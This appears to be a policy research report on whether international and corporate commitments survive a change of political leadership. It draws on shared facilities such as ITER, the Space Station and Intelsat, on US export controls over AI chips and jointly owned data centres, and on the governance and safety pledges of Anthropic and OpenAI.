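On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep the American space station, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. The same week, the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). Congress cancelled the collider that October. The station already had signed partners in Europe, Japan and Canada, while the collider had attracted few foreign commitments. That difference may have saved the station, although a one-vote margin could have many explanations.

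The partners invited Russia to join that December. In June 1994 the House voted for the station by 278 to 155, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The larger majority is often attributed to Russian membership, which gave the project a new diplomatic purpose. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the margin had already grown to 24 votes five days after the first close vote, according to AIP's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993).

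Unlike ITER, which pools ownership, the International Space Station leaves each partner owning and controlling the modules it supplies. Under the 1998 *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (Tractatenblad, 1998), a partner's right to use the station also depends on what it has contributed. The United States leads overall management. Any partner can leave on one year's notice under *Article 28 Withdrawal* (JAXA, 1998). If Canada leaves, it must hand over whatever the United States needs to keep the Canadian robotics working, in return for compensation, but the article places no matching duty on the United States.

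Funding is no more secure than membership. The International Space Station partners wanted an agreement between governments, not only between space agencies, because the project needed spending commitments over many years, according to *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014). But the agreement makes each partner's payments subject to available funds. When France signed, it declared that its share of the common operating costs would not exceed what its national budget allowed, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

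Technical dependence has held the partners together better than the legal terms. The Russian side provides most of the propulsion that keeps the station in orbit, and the American side supplies much of the electricity. After the space shuttle retired in 2011, only Russian spacecraft could carry crews there until 2020. NASA suspended most contact with Russia over the annexation of Crimea in 2014 but exempted the station. In 2022 Russia's space chief announced that the country would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

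Because of that dependence, Russia was able to charge NASA about $90 million for a single seat by 2020. The smaller partners also lost much of the value of their access to the station, even though they kept the access itself. In 2001, facing large cost overruns, the Bush administration dropped an American living module and a planned rescue vehicle without withdrawing from the project. The partners had expected a crew of six or seven, but it stayed at three or fewer until 2009, which left little time for the research that Europe, Japan and Canada had paid to do.

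### CERN and Russia's place in two laboratories

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, can survive the loss of any one member because many countries share its costs. Its 1953 convention requires member states to contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and the largest contributor, Germany, pays about a fifth. Each member has one vote on the council. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that Austria would leave, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

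The United States has never been a member of CERN. In 1997 it agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, mostly as equipment, and American scientists are among its heaviest users. Because the United States has no regular share of the budget to withhold, CERN is better protected from American politics than ITER is. However, American researchers rely on separate agreements that can lapse.

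Russia was an observer at CERN, and its institutes had built parts of the collider's detectors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council suspended its observer status and let the cooperation agreement end in November 2024. CERN kept a separate arrangement with an international institute near Moscow.

Russia has kept its seat at ITER. The agreement contains no procedure for expelling a member, and the project needed a 200-tonne ring-shaped magnet, nine metres wide, that Russia was building. Euronews (2022) reported that sanctions on Russian ships delayed the magnet from May to November 2022, but that Russia still sent it. Russia's science minister toured the site in July 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *Member visit* (2026). Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes Europe's dilemma over its continued reliance on Russian technology.

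Full membership probably explains much of the difference, but the two councils also differ politically. European states dominate CERN's council, while China and India sit on ITER's. The European Pravda opinion article *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) argues that a state which systematically violates international law should not keep its place at ITER without open political debate. The same objection applies to any facility designed to make expelling members difficult, because a rule that protects a small partner from a hostile American president will also protect a partner that attacks its neighbours.

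### Intelsat

Intelsat is the closest of these precedents to a benefit-sharing pledge. The United States led the world in communications satellites in the early 1960s, and in 1964 it joined other countries to build a jointly owned global network. Comsat, a company Congress had created to represent the United States, held 61% of the investment and the votes, and also managed the system.

The partners accepted this at first because they had few alternatives, then negotiated better terms. Under agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's investment share was based on its use of the network, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. The American share had fallen to roughly a fifth by the late 1990s. But a partner that wanted its own system still needed American rockets. The United States launched two Franco-German satellites in 1974 and 1975 on condition that they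 did not compete commercially with Intelsat, and the episode strengthened the European case for building the Ariane rocket.

Private competitors later made Intelsat look slow and privileged. In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it became a private company. Most members already accepted that privatisation was coming, but Congress used the size of the American market to dictate the timing and conditions, and weighted voting gave the members no defence against that pressure.

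Intelsat, a public satellite network jointly owned by its members, became a private company in July 2001. The satellites kept working, and the former owners became shareholders and customers. A small intergovernmental body remained to monitor the company's duty to serve poor and remote countries. Private equity firms bought the company in 2005.

### Partners who paid and lost access

In 1975 Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a company building a uranium enrichment plant in southern France. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the output, and the Shah's government also lent $1 billion for construction. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of Iran's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later asked for its share of the uranium, and France refused.

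France and Iran fought over the money until a 1991 settlement, under which France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained a shareholder but had no right to take uranium, and the plant ran until 2012 without delivering any to it. Iran was not simply shut out, since it had itself defaulted, and France had serious reasons not to supply a government it distrusted. But Iran's shares and loan gave it only a claim to compensation, because the plant stood on French soil.

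Turkey had a stronger claim to have met its commitments in the F-35 fighter programme. It joined as a development partner in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft, and had paid well over $1 billion by 2019. Turkish firms made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. The United States removed Turkey in July 2019, days after Turkey received its first Russian S-400 air defence equipment. American officials feared that the S-400 would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft.

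Turkey lost its place despite supplying those parts. The Pentagon estimated that finding other suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million, and it kept buying some Turkish parts during the changeover. The other eight partners then signed a new memorandum without Turkey. Turkey had formally received its first aircraft in 2018, but they stayed in the United States for pilot training. By 2025 Turkey had neither the jets nor a refund.

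### What went with survival and what went with access

| Case | The facility | The partner's access |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, 1998 | The others finished the design | The United States gave it up until 2003 |
| ITER, since 2022 | Construction continued | Russia kept its seat |
| Space Station | Operated throughout | Partners kept it, but small crews limited their research |
| CERN, 2024 | Kept running | Russian institutes lost it |
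| Intelsat, 2001 | Kept running as a private company | Members became shareholders and customers |
| Eurodif, after 1979 | Ran until 2012 | Iran kept its shares and received no uranium |
| F-35, 2019 | Production continued | Turkey lost its aircraft and its role |

Facilities survived a partner's withdrawal when the remaining partners could pay for them and had somewhere to work. It helped that CERN's funding was spread across its members and that ITER had design centres in Germany and Japan. A partner's access depended more on whether the others could do without it. Russia supplied things that ITER and the Space Station could not quickly replace, while the Pentagon could replace Turkey's parts at a tolerable cost. Paying in advance did not protect Iran or Turkey, and in both cases the government that wanted to exclude them controlled the site or the goods.

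This section covers only a few cases, chosen because they are well known. Projects that collapsed early attract less attention, so the list probably overstates how often shared facilities survive. Each case also combines several features, which makes their effects hard to separate. Russia kept its seat at ITER, for example, but nobody can tell from that one case whether the missing expulsion clause or Russia's magnet contribution mattered more.

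A president acting alone could not close a facility abroad but could make the American role in it largely nominal by withholding cash, delaying parts or vetoing decisions. Congress has limited that at ITER by providing more than twice what the administration requested for 2026. If Congress sides with the president, the United States can leave at little cost, as it did in 1998, and the partners' best protection is the ability to continue without it. Defying the courts would add little to the president's power over a foreign site, since ITER's members have not given any court the power to make them pay. Defiance would matter more for equipment in the United States, where a partner may own a machine and still be unable to take it home.

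## AI computing centres owned with allies

A computing centre looks easier to share than a fusion reactor, because partners could split the cost of the chips, install them in an allied country and divide the computing time. The chips would stay there if a later US president lost interest, but the centre would still need goods and services that mostly come from American companies, and Washington can restrict most of them without access to the site.

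### Where Washington could cut a partner off

| What the centre needs | How an administration could interfere | What joint ownership secures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Press manufacturers to serve American buyers first | Chips already delivered |
| Export licences | Refuse or revoke them | Nothing |
| A cloud operator | Order an American operator to stop serving a user | Little, unless a local company can take over |
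| Software and firmware | Stop updates and technical support | The versions already installed |
| Model weights | Block access to American models | Copies already stored at the centre |
| Staff | Forbid Americans to work there, or refuse visas for training | Nothing |
| Power and site | Very little, short of force | Both, if the host is a partner |

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. The United States controls exports of these chips even from Taiwan because the factories use American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences, which normally last four years, but it can suspend or revoke them without notice. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative, anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls.

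Chips that are already running are harder to stop. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its products contain no kill switches, so an administration probably could not turn off a foreign centre remotely. It could still forbid the manufacturer from repairing the chips or updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. In guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies, BIS (2026) told legitimate data centre operators they did not have to stop using their chips. The permission also covers servicing, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* points out that it lasts only "until further notice".

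An American cloud company that runs a foreign centre has to obey American sanctions. Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and the Associated Press later reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court as a whole. It has promised European customers that it will challenge in court any order to suspend their cloud services, and will keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland.

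Staff can leave even faster than software support ends. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days. A jointly owned centre that relied on American engineers could lose them the same way.

US export controls on model weights have recently loosened. The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models that developers had not released publicly. BIS soon stopped enforcing the rule and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. But the government blocked access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, while BIS was not enforcing that control, so it probably has other ways to restrict access to models.

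The host country has the advantage in electricity and land. At full capacity, the AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole United Arab Emirates (UAE) uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A government that supplies that much electricity can cut off American users too, which gives it bargaining power.

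### Proposals for a multinational project

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" usually want a large research centre whose chips are open to scientists from all member states. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European centre would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. One aim was to make Europe less dependent on American companies. Such a centre would not hold the United States to any pledge, though it might be useful to its members.

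William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that Intelsat is a neglected model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They reason that AGI, like Intelsat's satellite communications, would be mainly a commercial technology, whereas CERN does basic science. Intelsat also gave the leading country the largest share, which makes the model easier for a president to accept but would give a later president more to withhold.

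In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more radical version, the Multinational AGI Consortium. This single international body would do all of the most advanced AI development, and governments would ban such work everywhere else. The plan would combine a restraint pledge with a benefit-sharing pledge, and both would probably fail if the United States left.

After the United States left ITER in 1998, the other members were able to finish designing the reactor. Partners in an AI project would find it much harder to continue without the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined, and American companies use part of it.

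### American chips as a deposit

Chips held abroad could also back a restraint pledge, as in the escrow that Patell and Guest propose. The United States would still use the chips remotely to train and run AI models, but the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today.

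Using chips as the deposit is meant to solve the problem of when to return it. If the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, an aggressive administration could wait for that date and then attack. Chips can stay in escrow indefinitely because their owner can still use them. Alternatively, the host could return the assets a set number of years after American AI reached an agreed level of ability. Rivals would then have a limited period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

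The size of the deposit is a harder problem, because an amount that Congress would accept today could look trivial once AI had made the country much richer. Patell and Guest suggest letting the deposit grow with the economy and filling it with things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But artefacts probably would not restrain a government willing to threaten another country's survival.

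The figures on where chips have gone suggest that a deposit of chips could hold at most about one-fifth of the computing power the United States controls. If the country controlled all the computing power outside China and lost everything that was not on its own soil, it would lose 18 ÷ (72 + 18) of its total. A larger deposit would mean moving chips out of the United States or sending most new ones abroad.

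An aggressive US government might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest partly answer this by noting that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. For this to work, the host would need to detect the attack within hours and be willing to provoke a much stronger country.

A new president who planned to break the promise could first move the important work to centres at home and stop sending new chips to the host country. Within a few years the deposit would consist of old equipment, and the United States would lose little by forfeiting it. Choosing a host is also difficult, because American law restricts chip exports to most of the countries least exposed to American pressure.

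### Who owns the centres now under construction

The largest cross-border project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The U.S. and UAE presidents unveiled its first phase in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads a consortium with American partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centres.

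G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus, and hopes to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Its subsidiary Khazna has finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters described in May 2025, G42 would receive a fifth of the chips sent to the UAE, and American companies the rest. G42 and the American companies therefore share a campus, but each company has its own chips, and the US government owns none of it.

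American permission to buy advanced AI chips has depended on politics, and a president can grant it as a reward or withdraw it as a punishment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. The UAE had sought approval for mass purchases for years and got it only in July 2026, after helping the American military campaign in the Middle East, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

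In Europe, companies own most of the new centres. The British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced in July 2025 that they would each own half of a centre in northern Norway, with OpenAI as its first customer. OpenAI can leave when its contract ends, so this arrangement binds the United States even less than the one in Abu Dhabi.

Governments co-own supercomputers through EuroHPC, a European Union body that buys them with member states and some neighbouring countries. EuroHPC paid half the cost of LUMI, a machine in Finland, and a group of countries including Norway and Switzerland paid the other half. The contributors divide the computing time according to what they paid. The United States is not a member, but LUMI runs on processors from the American company AMD, and JUPITER, a newer EuroHPC machine in Germany, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The January 2025 framework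 would have put quotas on chips for several EU countries, including Poland.

The Trump administration prefers selling AI technology to owning computing centres with allies. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, models and applications, backed by federal loans and guarantees. A buyer may own the hardware but relies on American suppliers for everything needed to keep it up to date. The next president could end the programme by revoking the order.

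None of these arrangements gives the US government and an ally joint title to the same chips, so the full device remains untested.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Washington's control extends into data centres abroad. A regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

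"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Operators also have to add up the capacity of data centres they have linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

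The rule can apply long after a chip has left the United States. If an operator later begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, further transfers of the chips need a licence, even within the same country and even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. The rule also applies to American chips built into foreign machines. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

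BIS had for years taken the opposite view, advising in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The new rule narrowed that position without a vote in Congress and took effect on the day it was published, 60 days before public comments were due. A foreign partner therefore could not safely rely on a favourable BIS interpretation, even one that had stood for 17 years.

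BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions, and said that the United States still wanted other countries to adopt its technology. China is plainly the main target, but the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will divert them. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. A centre in Brazil could therefore qualify for chips without a licence if it belonged to an American company, but not if its parent were Brazilian. For those five countries, current policy favours American ownership over shared ownership.

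### How quickly a fixed centre falls behind

An administration may not need to touch the chips a partner already has. Since 2024 the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year, or doubled roughly every nine months, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). If that continued for a four-year presidential term of 48 months, sales would grow by a factor of

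2^(48 ÷ 9) ≈ **40**.

Suppose an allied centre opened on inauguration day with chips equal to 2% of that quarter's worldwide sales. If the new president refused every licence for more chips, the centre's chips would equal only 0.05% of quarterly sales by the end of the term. A ban on replacements and additions could therefore defeat a pledge to keep partners near the frontier of AI, even if the partners still owned every chip they had paid for.

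The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, puts growth at about sixfold in 2023 and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant. If sales doubled every 18 months, the centre's relative size would fall to about a sixth of what it was originally. Its relative size would fall faster if it mainly ran AI agents, because newer chips are especially good at that. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

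Apart from losses to broken chips, an ageing centre can run as many climate simulations in its fourth year as in its first, and more efficient AI models would let it do more with the same hardware. A pledge to support ordinary science or train engineers would therefore survive a ban on new chips much better than a pledge to give partners a constant share of the world's computing power.

Buying extra chips at the start cannot solve the problem when the required amount grows fortyfold. Congress could help by exempting chips for named centres from licensing, so that an administration would need a new law to block them. The partners could also choose software that runs on several companies' chips and train a local operator to take over. These steps would make switching suppliers easier, but few suppliers are outside American control.

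### Security and proliferation

The case against putting many advanced chips abroad is serious. Spies could steal model weights from a foreign centre, and a rival could rent its computing power through a front company. The centre may also be easier to attack. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the UAE is replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the project as a target.

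Choosing sites and users carefully would reduce these risks. A centre in a stable allied country could host only civilian research and models whose weights are already public, which would leave less to steal. The January 2025 framework also lists precautions. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* mentions requirements on a data centre's ownership, staff, supply chain and cybersecurity.

Someone must certify each precaution, and if that is a US agency, a hostile administration can close the centre by withholding the certificate. Dennis and colleagues recognise that making access conditional on safety rules could draw more countries into cooperation on AI risks, but that a powerful state could also use the conditions to force unrelated concessions. Instead of relying on a US agency, the partners could appoint a joint inspectorate in which the United States has a vote but no veto. For the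 most advanced models, Congress would probably, and reasonably, insist on an American veto.

### How far joint ownership would hold

Joint ownership protects the chips in an allied country from a president acting alone, but it protects little else. Under existing law, the president could refuse new licences, stop technical support and impose sanctions on a foreign operator. Lawsuits would be a weak defence, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions.

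Some partners could retaliate if the United States broke its commitments. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. That would give Washington a reason to hesitate if it owned a centre with those countries, much as Russia's magnet helped it keep its seat at ITER. Most developing countries, the usual recipients of benefit-sharing pledges, have no comparable leverage.

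A president with majorities in Congress could also repeal any licensing exemption and forbid American companies to work with the centre. Members of Congress have recently pushed for tighter chip controls more often than looser ones, so a bill to do this might win votes from both parties.

Defying the courts would add little to this power because judges have such a small role in export control. Defiance would matter mainly for chips that a partner had paid for but not yet received. A court order might be the partner's only way to get them released, and a president who ignored it could keep them in an American warehouse, much as the United States held on to Turkey's F-35s.

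## Safety and benefit commitments in AI company charters

A new president can immediately revoke an executive order but not a company's certificate of incorporation. American companies write and amend these certificates under state law, most often Delaware's, and a federal election does not change that law or who may vote on an amendment. A restraint that an AI company wrote into its certificate under a friendly administration would therefore still bind the company under a hostile one.

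State law offers incomplete protection. Delaware's legislature rewrote part of its corporation law within weeks in early 2025, after several large companies left or threatened to leave the state. A president also gains influence over a company's certificate of incorporation when the company needs federal approval. In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel only after the companies gave the government a "golden share", which allows the president to veto certain decisions.

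### Where companies put their promises

Lawyers often call the certificate of incorporation a charter, but OpenAI's 2018 *Charter* is only a published statement of principles. AI companies make promises in at least five kinds of document, and how far an outsider can rely on a promise depends largely on which kind contains it.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can sue over it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and shareholders together | Shareholders, and sometimes the state attorney general |
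| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names, such as the trustees or a large majority of shareholders | Whoever the agreement or trust law names |
| Published safety policy | The company | Almost nobody, though regulators can punish false statements |
| Model specification, which describes how an AI model should behave | The company | Almost nobody |
| Customer contract | The company and the customer together | Either of them |

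Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

A specific prohibition in a certificate would be much stronger. In Delaware, any shareholder can ask a court to stop a company from doing something its certificate gives it no power to do, and the state's attorney general can also sue. A clause forbidding a company to build a named type of weapon could be enforced this way. Anthropic's stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity", is far too general for that. It has also changed once. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

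### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

In practice, public benefit corporation law mostly permits directors to turn down profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it merely because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on public debate as well as the price.

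Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, and they must own 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* reported a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic before its share sale. At that valuation, 2% would have been $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold makes a suit possible. Winning is much harder, because Delaware law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.

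A public benefit corporation can also become an ordinary company. Since 2020, Delaware has required only board approval and a simple majority of the voting stock for the change, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires more.

### Anthropic after its public offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, describes its governance structure as "novel". The company's five classes of stock separate ownership from control. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how they work in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

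| Holder | Voting power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No vote on general shareholder matters |
| The founders' company (one Class F share) | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, including elections for the other directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Public investors (Class A) | At most 49.9% of the same votes | Cannot outvote a united group of founders |
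| Employees (Class E) | Votes on a few specified matters | No say on anything else |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Shares gain a vote when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them |

The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees choose four of the seven directors, but the S-1 denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees objected to a new model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

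Seven founders control the Class F share, and any four of them can decide its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public investors.

The trust's control over the board can be overridden. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the offering, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangement as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Outside investors therefore have little chance of removing Anthropic's commitments, but the people who run the company could if enough staff agreed.

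A vacancy can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, so its directors held only half the occupied seats and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust agreement was still secret then, as was a voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could appoint. A foreign government would have needed to see both agreements to judge the trust's independence.

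### OpenAI's charter and its foundation

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The charter was still on OpenAI's website after the company restructured in 2025, but OpenAI has apparently never acted on this clause. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies, and no rival can sue if OpenAI decides wrongly. The clause also covers foreign projects, so an administration could use export controls to forbid OpenAI from assisting them.

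OpenAI's commitments to two state governments are much firmer. Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there, before it could reorganise its business. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the equity and the power to appoint and remove every director.

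The agreement with California also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee block a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The terms Delaware announced require the commercial company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

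The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce these commitments, and neither answers to the president. But voters elect both, and a future attorney general might accept weaker terms. An expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Whether the guardians would use their powers

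Defenders see these structures as a way to raise enormous sums without letting investors control how a company handles danger. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as part of a legal design that would commit Anthropic to safety while letting investors profit. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, and also called it "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people.

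In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about AI safety, so the episode did not directly test a safety commitment. But it showed that a board may be unable to use its formal powers if the staff are prepared to leave.

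An older case of political pressure comes from outside AI. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states pulled pension money out of Unilever. Because Unilever owned the assets, it was then able to sell the Israeli business to a local company that kept the sales going. The board sued, failed to get an emergency order and settled.

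The foundation's directors might also be reluctant to intervene. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 settlement is better than earlier proposals that would have left the foundation with little control. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but can't vote.

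Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, rather than relying on each company's own design. If states adopted that rule, a company could not abolish the committee by amending its certificate of incorporation, though it would still choose the members.

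### Companies that weakened their own policies

Published policies have changed much more often than certificates of incorporation. In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

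The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the S-1, where Anthropic agrees to host outside evaluators but treats any slowing of AI development as a step for the whole industry.

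This reasoning is plausible, since a pause by one company may only let a less careful one take the lead. It also means that the pledge was weakest in the situation it was written for, a race in which stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. The pledge lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Executive Order 14110.

Competition has loosened other companies' promises too. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Two months later OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

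### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposed a benefit-sharing pledge in which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any vast profits they later made. The pledge would cost a firm almost nothing at first, and the firm might accept it for the goodwill it would earn from governments and employees.

The clause works like an income tax with rising rates, but sets the brackets as shares of the world's total output. In one illustrative schedule, a firm gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and a company earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe

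(1% × $900 billion) + (20% × $1 trillion) = **$209 billion**.

The clause avoids the main weakness of a fixed endowment because its brackets grow with the world economy. But a firm could move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, or amend the clause once large profits looked likely. To prevent that, the firm would have to make the promise in a contract with a party that could sue, such as a foundation abroad.

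No leading AI company appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit will receive more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but nothing obliges it to spend the proceeds in other countries. Anthropic has pledged stock and its founders have pledged their wealth, but these gifts are not linked to future profits.

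### Whether a foreign government could enforce a charter

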